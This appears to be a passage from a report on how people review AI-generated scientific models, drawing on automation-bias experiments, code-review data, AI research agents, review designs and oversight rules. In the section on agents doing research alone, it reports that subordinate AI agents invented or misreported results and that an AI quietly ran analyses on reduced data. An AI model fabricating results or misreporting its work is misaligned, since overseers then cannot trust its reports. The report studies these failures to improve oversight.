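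A model reviewer could similarly correct a strange growth rate and then an implausible death rate without realising that both came from a missing process. The model would improve, but the next version from the same pipeline would have the same fault.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also discuss earlier work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found no general automation bias. Participants in that earlier work relied more on an algorithm's negative verdict when it concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped minority. People may therefore accept advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. If this applies to scientific models, an ecologist who thinks food drives starfish outbreaks would be more easily reassured when a food-based model passes its checks than when a predator-based model does.

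Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can also put people off using it, even when it would help them. A reviewer who finds that several automated test failures were false alarms could easily start to ignore every failure, including one caused by a sign error.

### Do these effects apply to reviewing scientific models?

None of these experiments asked people to review a scientific model. The closest is the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, in which social scientists looked for coding errors in published papers. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. They may have trusted it too much or lost time using it, and no one showed them a list of passed tests. We therefore have to judge whether the four effects apply to reviewing scientific models by how similar the tasks are.

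The decline of attention during a watch is the least likely to matter. Mackworth's participants had about a second to notice a skip, whereas a reviewer can work at her own pace and return to an equation later. Reading several hundred lines of code is tiring, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists memory-demanding tasks among those in which sensitivity may really decline, but reading code is different from watching for a brief signal. The risk is probably greater for someone who must quickly check 60 short candidates in one sitting.

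Complacency should depend on what else the reviewer has to do. An ecologist who sets aside a day for one reef model is more like the participants who only had to watch gauges, who did well. One who fits the review between teaching and her own research is more like those with three tasks, although the tasks in the simulator competed from second to second, and these experiments did not test competition over days. The other conditions for complacency may well be present, since models pass the same tests month after month and a fault the reviewer misses may not become apparent for years, if ever.

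Automation bias should carry over mainly as errors of omission. "Tests passed" is usually true of what the tests covered, but the reviewer may also take it as reassurance about things the tests didn't cover. This resembles the flight computer that failed to report an event. The mammography experiment is less similar because the radiologists saw a definite answer that was wrong. It becomes more relevant if the pipeline includes an AI reviewer that writes "the structure is plausible", because the ecologist could then agree with a wrong verdict.

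The benefit found in mammography may not carry over to reviewing scientific models either. An AI that marks a suspicious area shows a radiologist where to look, but a list of passed tests doesn't show a reviewer which parts of a model to check. A test report that identified the model's least certain parts would be more like the mammography systems that helped.

The prevalence effect should apply to a reviewer who has learned how rare flaws are, since the reasoning behind the threshold doesn't depend on the task. But someone who reviews only a few models a year has little chance to learn this. If 1 in 17 models is flawed, there is a 55% chance that none of the first ten she reviews is flawed, and she may conclude that flaws hardly ever occur. In a pipeline where most passing models are flawed, a reviewer should become more suspicious, provided someone tells her when she is wrong.

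Using AI may also gradually weaken people's skills. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who regularly used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Their detection rate when working without AI fell from 28.4% before it was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so other changes could explain the fall. Ecologists who stop building models themselves might likewise get worse at judging them over time.

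The earlier calculation about the order of tests and review assumed that seeing "tests passed" would lower a reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 40%. These experiments make a drop plausible when the reviewer is busy or the report contains a verdict, but they don't support any particular size. The experiment suggested earlier, on models with a known structure, could measure the drop if only half the specialists saw the test results. Researchers would need about 95 reviews of flawed models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 40%. They would also need enough sound models to keep flaws as rare as they are in practice. If 1 in 17 models were flawed, each group would need about 1,600 reviews in total, which may be why nobody has run this experiment.

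## What happens to review in working teams

Software companies review thousands of code changes and record who reviewed each one. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually submits a *pull request*, which shows the proposed change line by line. Colleagues can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it, and someone then merges it. These reviewers are doing their ordinary jobs under deadlines, and software has often tested the change before they read it, much as in a modelling pipeline.

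### Fewer comments after automated testing

Many teams use *continuous integration*, in which software builds the program and runs its tests whenever someone proposes a change. In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) found that people discussed pull requests less after their projects adopted continuous integration.

Reviewers may write fewer comments because the tests now catch some mistakes, or because they see that the tests passed and read less of the code. Both could produce the same drop, so someone would have to compare what the comments were about before and after the switch. In reviews of starfish models, if reviewers are as careful as before, comments about negative coral cover should disappear once a test checks for it, while comments about missing predators should stay as common as they were.

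Participation is another measure of review. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018), which used 578,000 automated builds from more than 1,000 open-source projects, found that participation in reviews was related to whether the build had passed. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), reviewers participate more when builds are frequent and when they pass. This is consistent with the drop in discussion, since more people could take part while each writes less. These findings are only correlations, and busy projects may simply have more builds and more reviewers.

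The same literature review describes a study of changes that noticeably affected a program's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. Architecture is the closest thing in software to a model's structure. Only 31% of the reviews discussed the effect on it. Some of the other reviewers may have noticed the effect and had no objection, but their reviews don't show whether they considered it.

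### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

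The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The table also shows roughly how the counts changed for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming that the earlier shares applied then.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
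|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests with written comments rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. Complacency may have played a part, but the figures are also consistent with each reviewer having time for only about three written reviews a month while the number of pull requests tripled and their median size nearly doubled. The records don't show how closely reviewers read the changes they approved without comment.

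Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. This creates the same ambiguity as continuous integration, because an AI reviewer may have already made the comment a person would have written. Late in the period, the company also started to approve some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review was due to a management decision rather than a lapse by reviewers.

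Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. He et al. compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, both kinds were about equally likely to receive a human review. The AI-authored ones drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Since the company chose which pull requests to label, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

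### Why steady revert rates don't settle the matter

If less review had let more faults through, one would expect more *reverts*, which are changes that undo earlier ones. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out other problems, such as undetected defects or code that is harder to maintain.

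A team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The revert rate could therefore stay the same while quality got worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of changes are faulty and the team finds and reverts half of them. The revert rate is 2%. If 8% are faulty and the team reverts only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2%, but the share of changes that are faulty and stay in the code rises from 2% to 6%. With the growth in volume at this company, about 19 faulty changes would stay in the code for every 2 before.

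Steady revert rates could also mean that the reviews the company dropped had seldom found anything. The records can't show which explanation is right, but the company could find out by having experienced engineers examine a random sample of the unreviewed changes.

Mistakes in a scientific model might be even harder to notice than mistakes in a business application. Customers complain when software crashes, but a mistake like the fisheries agents' only makes the predicted catch too low. A fisheries scientist might discover the mistake years later, or might attribute the higher actual catch to a good season.

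### Which changes people skip

Open-source records help show whether AI has made people less careful in general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and that rate held steady. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

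The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a small number of very active contributors cause it. Among contributors the researchers call "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI can't explain the whole difference. The detection methods also miss some AI use, so some of the "non-AI" pull requests probably involved AI.

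*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Surprisingly, AI-assisted changes by contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those by core members. These contributors may have had easier tasks, a possibility the study recommends investigating.

Developers report using AI to cope with review. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests, 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention, and 89% said they checked whether AI comments were valid. Interviews suggested that people turned to AI review because review volume was rising, rather than AI review causing the increase.

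Ecologists don't usually review dozens of pull requests a month, and the median change at He and colleagues' company, 61 lines, is much shorter than a reef model. The comparison fits best when an evolutionary search produces many candidates or when a modelling team lets an AI revise the same model every day. Such a team could easily end up with an ecologist who carefully reviews three versions a month and approves the rest without careful review.

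### Research that AI agents did alone

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge AI agents' work on complete research projects. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the AI model and further credits for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

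Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and to dense writing. On the persona paper, David Africa thought that the agent had picked its five main personality traits by hand and that one of its measures might be circular. On the other paper, Viet Nguyen said the agent had committed a "proof by example" fallacy when it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could.

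A reviewer of the herd models could make the same kind of objection. If an AI tried three ways for crowding to affect births, found that none improved the fit, and reported that crowding doesn't affect births, its conclusion could be unjustified even if every number in the report was right.

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed problems with rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught them each time. An automated check of the papers' numbers against the programs' output would therefore probably have found few errors. However, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which software could have caught without a reviewer.

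The timing of the mistakes suggests that expert review should start early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before its original deadline. The human reviewers first graded the work days later, when they could reject it but not redirect it. An expert who had seen the plans and early results on the first day could have asked for better data while there was plenty of time to collect them.

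However, the agents did receive criticism along the way and made poor use of it. They sent drafts to several AI reviewers. One of these, set up as a conference referee, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The AI reviewers raised many of the points that the human experts later made, but listed them among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not change their approach. An early human review would have helped only if the expert had made clear which objection was fatal and had the authority to make the agents start again.

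The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months answering the same question in a different way, which could have made them harsher. Unlike METR's study of merged code, the comparison included no human-written work, so we can't tell how often these reviewers would have rejected good papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They released the reviews so that others could judge them, and found similar failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two research questions are still too few to estimate how often agents fail, and both were in machine learning, where there is no natural system, such as an animal or a river, to check the model against.

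### Supervising an AI through a reproduction

A project at the University of North Carolina and the University of Massachusetts kept researchers involved from start to finish. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and FABRIC, a research network of computers at 35 sites, to reproduce published studies of internet traffic, simulations of molecules, and the genes that help a bacterium survive stress.

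In Thareja and colleagues' workflow, the AI first wrote a specification of the software, data, order of steps and expected results. A researcher corrected and approved it before the AI wrote any code, then reviewed the code before running it and the results afterwards. Thareja and colleagues found this process more efficient than repeatedly repairing faulty scripts. They designed the early review partly to catch errors, such as an unsuitable statistical test, before they affected the rest of the work.

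Most of the reported corrections came from the genetics project. The AI ran some analyses on reduced datasets, which made the results statistically meaningless, and an expert had to identify which analyses needed the full data. A biologist also corrected its choice of statistical tests and its description of what certain groups of genes do. For several stages, the AI couldn't work out which scripts needed the output of others, so the biologist had to tell it what order to run them in. Thareja and colleagues believe that without this expertise, several of the errors would probably have ended up in the results.

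The reduced datasets also show that approving a specification doesn't remove the need for a later check, because the problem was discovered only after the AI had run those analyses. A specification might say "compare gene activity across strains" without saying how many measurements the comparison needs. An ecologist could approve a plan to fit a starfish model to survey data and only later discover that the AI had used two reefs out of 25 to save time.

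| Project | Researcher's hours with AI | Estimated hours by hand | Prompts from researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic | 12 | 70 | 8 |
| Molecular simulations | 6 | 25 | 10 |
| Genetics | 10 | 60 | 15 |

The three projects took 28 hours with AI, including time spent reviewing code, fixing errors and writing prompts, compared with an estimated 155 hours by hand. The researchers based the manual estimates on their memory of similar work, and Thareja and colleagues warn that these may be too high. Even if the true figure were half as large, AI would have saved about 50 hours. But the paper doesn't break the hours down by correction, so we can't tell whether an hour spent on the specification prevented more errors than an hour spent on the results.

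A reproduction is also unusually easy to review because the reviewer can compare it with a published answer. Berent Aldikacti, first author of the original genetics study, co-authored the reproduction, and the original team reviewed the results. An expert reviewing a new reef model would have no published answer to compare it with and would usually know the data in less detail.

Even with this help, not every discrepancy had an obvious explanation. The reproduction fully supported six of the genetics study's eight conclusions and partly supported another. It did not support the eighth, a ranking of bacterial strains by how much their response to stress differed, because a different strain came out on top. Thareja and colleagues attribute this to missing data for one strain. That may be right if the analysis adjusts all the strains together, but the missing strain was neither the original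 top strain nor the new one. A reviewer would want to see the original analysis rerun without that strain before accepting the explanation.

### More ideas than anyone can test

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

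A longer backlog isn't necessarily a problem. A lab that can run ten experiments a year may be better off choosing them from 100 ideas than from 20, if it can recognise the good ones. The survey doesn't show whether labs can do this, because the researchers didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google who co-led the study, says his impression was that many of them were worth considering.

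The backlog matters most for claims about a model that need new data to settle. An AI might produce 50 models of the herd in an afternoon, but the warden still has to wait for the breeding season to count newborns. Managers who want an answer sooner may ask an ecologist to choose among the models without the count.

Checking also takes up some of the time saved. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Gamble puts the average saving at about seven hours a week, so a quarter is about an hour and three quarters. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the teams without AI that found a major error took longer than that, on average, to find the first one. Most of what scientists check each week is presumably smaller than a published analysis, but anyone who uses AI to write whole models should probably plan for more checking than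 this.

The survey recruited people through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and all the answers are self-reported. Google also sells the AI tools that the survey covered. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, similarly describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. It draws on conversations with ten of the laboratory's own researchers and engineers.

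### Errors that nobody noticed

All these sources leave out errors that nobody noticed. A company's records include only the faults that someone reported or reverted. Thareja and colleagues could list only the mistakes that a researcher caught. A scientist who spends two hours a week checking AI output can't tell a survey what she missed. If a team reports that its expert corrected four errors, the expert may have found every error or only four out of 40.

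A team could estimate how many errors its reviewers missed with a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a model. Another, working separately, finds 10, including 6 of the first reviewer's 12. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found. If she also found half of all the errors, the model has about 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so about 4 remain undetected.

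The estimate depends on the two reviews being independent. If both reviewers read the same reassuring test report, or if some errors are hard for anyone to see, the reviewers will tend to find the same errors, and more will remain than estimated.

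## Ways of arranging review: what has been tested and what official guidance asks

An ecologist has limited time to review a model, but the modelling team can decide what she sees, in what order, and who else reviews it. Researchers have tested several such arrangements on X-ray images and simple online tasks. Studies of AI-assisted modelling describe similar arrangements but usually don't measure whether they help a reviewer catch more errors.

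### Judging before seeing the answer

The ecologist can reduce anchoring by writing down her expectations before she opens the model. Her list also makes it easier to notice a process missing from the model.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested a related arrangement with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's assessment with each image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's and could change their answers. A red triangle marked every finding for which the AI's confidence was at least 60%.

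The effect of the triangle is clearest close to that cut-off, where the AI was almost equally confident about findings with and without one.

| AI's confidence | Triangle | Reported by radiologists who saw the AI at once | Reported by radiologists who judged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

Reports rose at the cut-off by 15 percentage points among radiologists who judged the X-rays before seeing the AI's diagnoses, and by 28 points in the other group. Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's, so most of their 15-point rise must come from differences between the X-rays. The 13-point difference between the groups is a rough measure of the triangle's influence. A "passed" label may affect someone reviewing a model in the same way, since a model with an error just under the limit is hardly better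 than one just over it.

Judging first made the radiologists more independent but not measurably more accurate. On findings experts usually agree about, they did slightly worse than the other group when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly better when it was wrong (66% against 62%). With so few participants, the second difference could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first, 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone.

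The radiologists who judged first also kept 95% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI. An ecologist who has written "crowding reduces births" may be just as reluctant to change her mind when the evidence favours an effect on deaths instead. But judging first adds little time, because both groups spent about three minutes on each image. Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with non-experts. Judging first slightly improved predictions in one and made no difference in the other.

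### Making quick agreement harder

A team can also make it harder for a reviewer to agree without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the pictures it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

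Some participants worked without AI, while others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to ask for the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
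| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those pictures. Across all pictures, the forcing designs led to almost no improvement. A rough calculation from the table suggests this is because they lowered accuracy when the AI was right, to about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. The forcing designs are therefore most useful when following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

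The explanations did not protect people from wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of checking its content. An LLM's fluent explanation of its own starfish equations could reassure an ecologist in the same way.

None of the three designs required participants to give reasons. Doctors use other forcing techniques that do, such as having to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. For the herd, the equivalent would be to ask, "What would the records look like if crowding raised deaths instead?" An ecologist would have to think of the rival model to answer, and might realise that the records would look the same under either model. This experiment doesn't show how well such questions work, and its participants were not experts.

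People also tended to trust and like the AI less when they were better at catching its mistakes. A team that chooses the form of review its reviewers say they prefer may therefore end up with a poor one.

### Planting known errors

Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, so software called threat image projection adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. Screeners see more targets this way, and their managers can measure how many they find.

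Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tested several ways to stop people from missing rare targets in laboratory searches. Most failed, but short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped, and the improvement lasted when targets became rare again.

Planted errors might help the reviewer from the signal detection example catch more real flaws. She receives 85 models, of which 5 are flawed, and at her best threshold she rejects only 14% of the flawed ones. If the team adds 15 models with planted flaws, 20 of the 100 are flawed. Her best threshold then falls from 2.60 to 1.67, and she rejects 43% of the flawed models. She would catch about two of the five real flaws instead of fewer than one. But she also has 15 more models to read and wrongly rejects about 4 sound models instead of almost none.

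That calculation assumes she adjusts her threshold perfectly and can't tell planted flaws from real ones. A weapon looks much the same in any bag, but a useful flaw in a scientific model has to suit that model. Changing a sign at random would mostly produce models that the tests reject. A better planted flaw would move the effect of crowding from births to deaths, which leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged.

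A team with only a few models a year could instead plant errors in a copy of one model. It would need to keep a list of the planted errors and make sure none ends up in the release.

### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers can work separately and then compare their findings. This protects the team from one person's blind spots or unusual opinions, as long as neither sees the other's notes before finishing their own review.

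*Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction in systematic reviews* (Buscemi et al., 2006) tested the value of independence on a different task, copying data from published trials into a medical review. Having one person extract the data and another check it took about 36% less time than having two people extract it separately, but produced about 22% more errors. A second ecologist who reads the first one's report and agrees with it is like the checker, and she would probably add more by reviewing the equations herself.

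The team also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose each of two reviewers rejects 77% of flawed models and 23% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one objection is enough to reject a model, the pair will reject about 95% of flawed models but also about 40% of sound ones. If both must object, they will reject only about 5% of sound models but about 60% of flawed ones. It makes more sense for them to discuss the specific term they disagree about, or to settle the point with a test or a published measurement.

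### Sending only uncertain cases to an expert

When an expert has too much to read, software can choose what they see. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) introduces a system that builds a *process twin*, a live model of a factory's production process, from the plant's documents. The software connects each step to data from the machines and refers only ambiguous, safety-critical connections to an operator. For example, an operator might have to confirm which of two sensors measures an oven's temperature, but not the name of every conveyor.

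Gärdström, Jørgensen and Ma (2026), in *Agentic Generative AI for Methodology-Grounded Modelling from Unstructured Documents*, describe a system that maps business networks, links each element to its source document and holds every proposed change for human review. In a test on a single document, the AI's output scored 0.947 for text-based extraction, which covers the organisations and their roles, but only 0.431 for the interactions between them. SPELL's food webs had a similar weakness. A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the interactions.

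The Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier tested this kind of triage. An AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Because a radiologist still read every examination, the trial's good results don't support leaving low-risk cases entirely to software.

Triage can only catch errors in the parts of a model where the software's output is uncertain. Suppose a generated food web has 100 links, of which 10 are wrong. Repeated runs give different results for 20 links, including 6 of the wrong ones. An expert who reads only those 20 can find at most 6 errors, and the other 4 will stay in the model. Reading a random sample of the other 80 links would give the team a rough estimate of how many errors they contain.

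### Reviewing structure before fitting

A reviewer who sees a model's structure before the software fits any numbers can't be swayed by a good fit. *On Integrating Resilience and Human Oversight into LLM-Assisted Modeling Workflows* (P and Karanjkar, 2026) describes FactoryFlow, an open-source factory simulation tool that separates building the structure from estimating the numbers. An LLM reads a description of the factory, lists its assumptions and connects ready-made components such as machines, conveyor belts and buffers. The user checks a block diagram of the result and can correct the description, the assumptions or the code. A separate program estimates numbers such as processing times from sensor data.

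FactoryFlow runs its automated checks only after users have accepted the structure, so they review it without the reassurance of passed tests. But they may spend time on mistakes that software could have caught, such as a machine with no connections.

P and Karanjkar counted the LLM's errors on 35 factory models by comparing each with a correct version. In one case, the LLM misread a sentence about two buffers and added a nonexistent machine between them. In another, it had to put something between the second and fourth machines but replaced the existing machine instead, which left parts of the line disconnected. Software can detect the disconnected parts, but someone who doesn't know the factory would not notice an extra machine with valid connections.

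The format in which the LLM writes the structure affects how many errors it makes and how easy the output is to review. A grid of 100 by 100 machines takes about five lines of Python with loops, which a reviewer can read properly, but more than 50,000 lines if the LLM has to list every machine and connection. For one smaller production line, the LLM made 10 errors in the list format and 2 in Python. In the same way, a reef model that applies one equation to every reef should state that equation once.

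The error counts come from one LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the study didn't measure how many errors people noticed on the diagrams. Factory staff know which machine feeds which, but ecologists may disagree about the structure of a reef food web. A search like AIME's would also keep changing the structure after the review.

An ecologist who doesn't read code could check a plain-language version of the model instead. In *LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models*, Guta and Kusper (2025) use an LLM to turn written requirements for a web shop into diagrams. Fixed rules then translate the diagrams back into sentences for the person who wrote the requirements to check. They chose fixed rules over an LLM for this step because they wanted a translation that people could explain and verify. An LLM might also write what that person meant instead of what the diagram contains.

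For the starfish model, a rule could turn −pFS into "fish remove starfish, and twice as many fish remove twice as many". If the code had a plus sign, the sentence would read "fish add starfish", and an ecologist would object. But literal translations can be hard to use. In the web shop, for the requirement "Add item to cart with quantity", the tool returned a description of data fields and their relationships. Guta and Kusper conclude that their tool isn't ready for practical use.

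Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) have researchers check and correct ChatGPT's output at each of four steps: identifying the parts of a planning problem, exploring different people's perspectives on it, combining the parts into one model and writing the Python code. They tried this workflow on two hypothetical problems, one about pollution in a lake and the other about a wind-power producer's bids in an electricity market, and obtained acceptable models after a few rounds. This shows that the workflow is usable, but not that four checks find more errors than one.

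### One review of the starfish model

The toy starfish model from the first section can show how these arrangements might work together. Suppose managers want to know whether protecting fish would prevent outbreaks on a particular reef. The numbers below are invented.

| Point of review | Question | Evidence supplied | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | What must a model contain to answer the managers? | Their question and a summary of the data | No fish in the plan, or no variation in the fish records |
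| Proposed structure | Is each link real, and is anything missing? | Equations and a plain-language version, without scores | A wrong sign, or no process for something the question depends on |
| After automated tests | Does the model behave as expected, and do the acceptable fits agree? | Fitted values and runs with no coral and with twice the fish | Behaviour that contradicts observations |
| Finished model | Does the code match the approved structure, and do the claims match the evidence? | Code, change record, test results and rival models | An unexplained change, or a firm claim on which the rivals disagree |
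| Later use | Does the model contain the part that the new question would change? | The new question and the list of approved uses | No such part |

At the specification stage, the ecologist writes down that starfish eat coral and that emperor fish eat starfish. She adds that outbreaks grow rapidly, end abruptly and spread between reefs through drifting larvae, as Stewart, Downie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Larval dispersal models predict reefs that experience crown-of-thorns starfish outbreaks receive more larvae*. She also notes the source of each expectation. According to AIMS's *Protecting fish on the Great Barrier Reef helps prevent crown-of-thorn starfish outbreaks* (2025), the protections adopted in 2004 probably reduced outbreaks, but the evidence for this comes from modelling, so using it to test the new model would only compare one model with another.

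She notices that every term in the starfish equation contains S, so the model predicts that a reef with no starfish will never have any. This would be acceptable for a reef that already has them, but not for predicting when an outbreak will start. She sends the structure back, and the team adds a term for larvae that arrive from other reefs.

She also sees that the model's starfish die at the same rate with or without food. She could reject this assumption at once, but running the model without coral will show how much it matters. Suppose the fitted death rate is 0.6 a year. Without new arrivals, the number of starfish would halve about every 14 months. If divers have seen populations collapse within a few months of losing their coral, the model is wrong and needs a term for starvation. If the records show a slower decline, the simplification may be good enough.

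Suppose the model passes that check, but fish numbers barely changed during the recorded years. Fish could then account for either 0.1 or 0.5 of the 0.6 death rate, as in the earlier example, and both versions would fit equally well. Starfish can replace their losses only where coral cover is above (m + pF)/(eg). If eg is 2 and coral cover is measured as a fraction of the seabed, this threshold is 30% in both versions.

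Doubling the fish raises the threshold to 35% in the first fit and 55% in the second. If coral never covers more than half of this reef, starfish could still sustain themselves under the first fit, but under the second they could persist only through larvae from elsewhere. The ecologist has no reason to reject the model's structure. But until the team finds data from reefs where fish numbers varied, she should reject the claim that protecting fish will prevent outbreaks.

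A second ecologist, who took no part in the earlier steps, reviews the finished model. She checks what has changed since the structure was approved and whether the report mentions both fits. If the team approves the model for forecasting only, the release should state this.

A year later, somebody asks whether reducing farm run-off would help. According to AIMS's *Coral-eating starfish outbreaks may be driven from the land and the deep sea* (2026), starfish larvae eat phytoplankton, which bloom when floods or deep water bring more nutrients. The model doesn't include nutrients or phytoplankton, so it can't predict the effect of cleaner water. A reviewer should reject this use even though the model is still suitable for its original purpose.

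### What official texts require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since the marketing professionals in an earlier experiment missed critical flaws despite repeated warnings that the AI often made mistakes.

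Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 doesn't set a detection rate that overseers must achieve.

These rules probably cover few scientific models. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and certain medical devices, but not reef management itself. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A purpose-built research pipeline could qualify, but a general chatbot would not. The pipeline might lose the exemption if an agency used it for routine management.

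Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The British government's Aqua Book is closer to scientific modelling. The Treasury published it in 2015, after mistakes in the analysis for a rail franchise competition led to a review of government models. It calls for quality assurance throughout a project, and more of it when the stakes are higher. It requires both verification and validation, and distinguishes the analyst from the person who assures the quality of the work. An ecologist's sign-off on a finished model would therefore not satisfy it by itself.

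The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in decisions about drugs on how a model will be used. The guidance proposes seven steps, from defining the question to deciding whether the model is adequate for it. The required evidence depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The model's influence is high if AI alone decides which patients need monitoring after taking a drug, and lower if other evidence also informs the decision. A company could be tempted to count a reviewer's approval as other evidence even if the reviewer seldom rejects anything.

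A separate FDA guidance from 2023 covers mechanistic models in applications for medical devices. One of its categories of evidence is model plausibility, meaning the reasons for choosing the equations, assumptions and parameters. A company can't submit an expert's statement that the model is plausible in place of those reasons.

Guidance on health-economic models covers face validity in more detail. *Model Transparency and Validation* (Eddy and colleagues, 2012), from a task force of two professional societies, asks people with expertise in the problem to judge a model's structure, data sources, problem formulation and results. The AdViSHE checklist (Vemer and colleagues, 2016) asks modellers whether experts have judged the conceptual model, the input data and the outcomes. Experts therefore judge the model at several points, including one before there is any output to influence them.

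| Text | When review happens | Who may do it | What it must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
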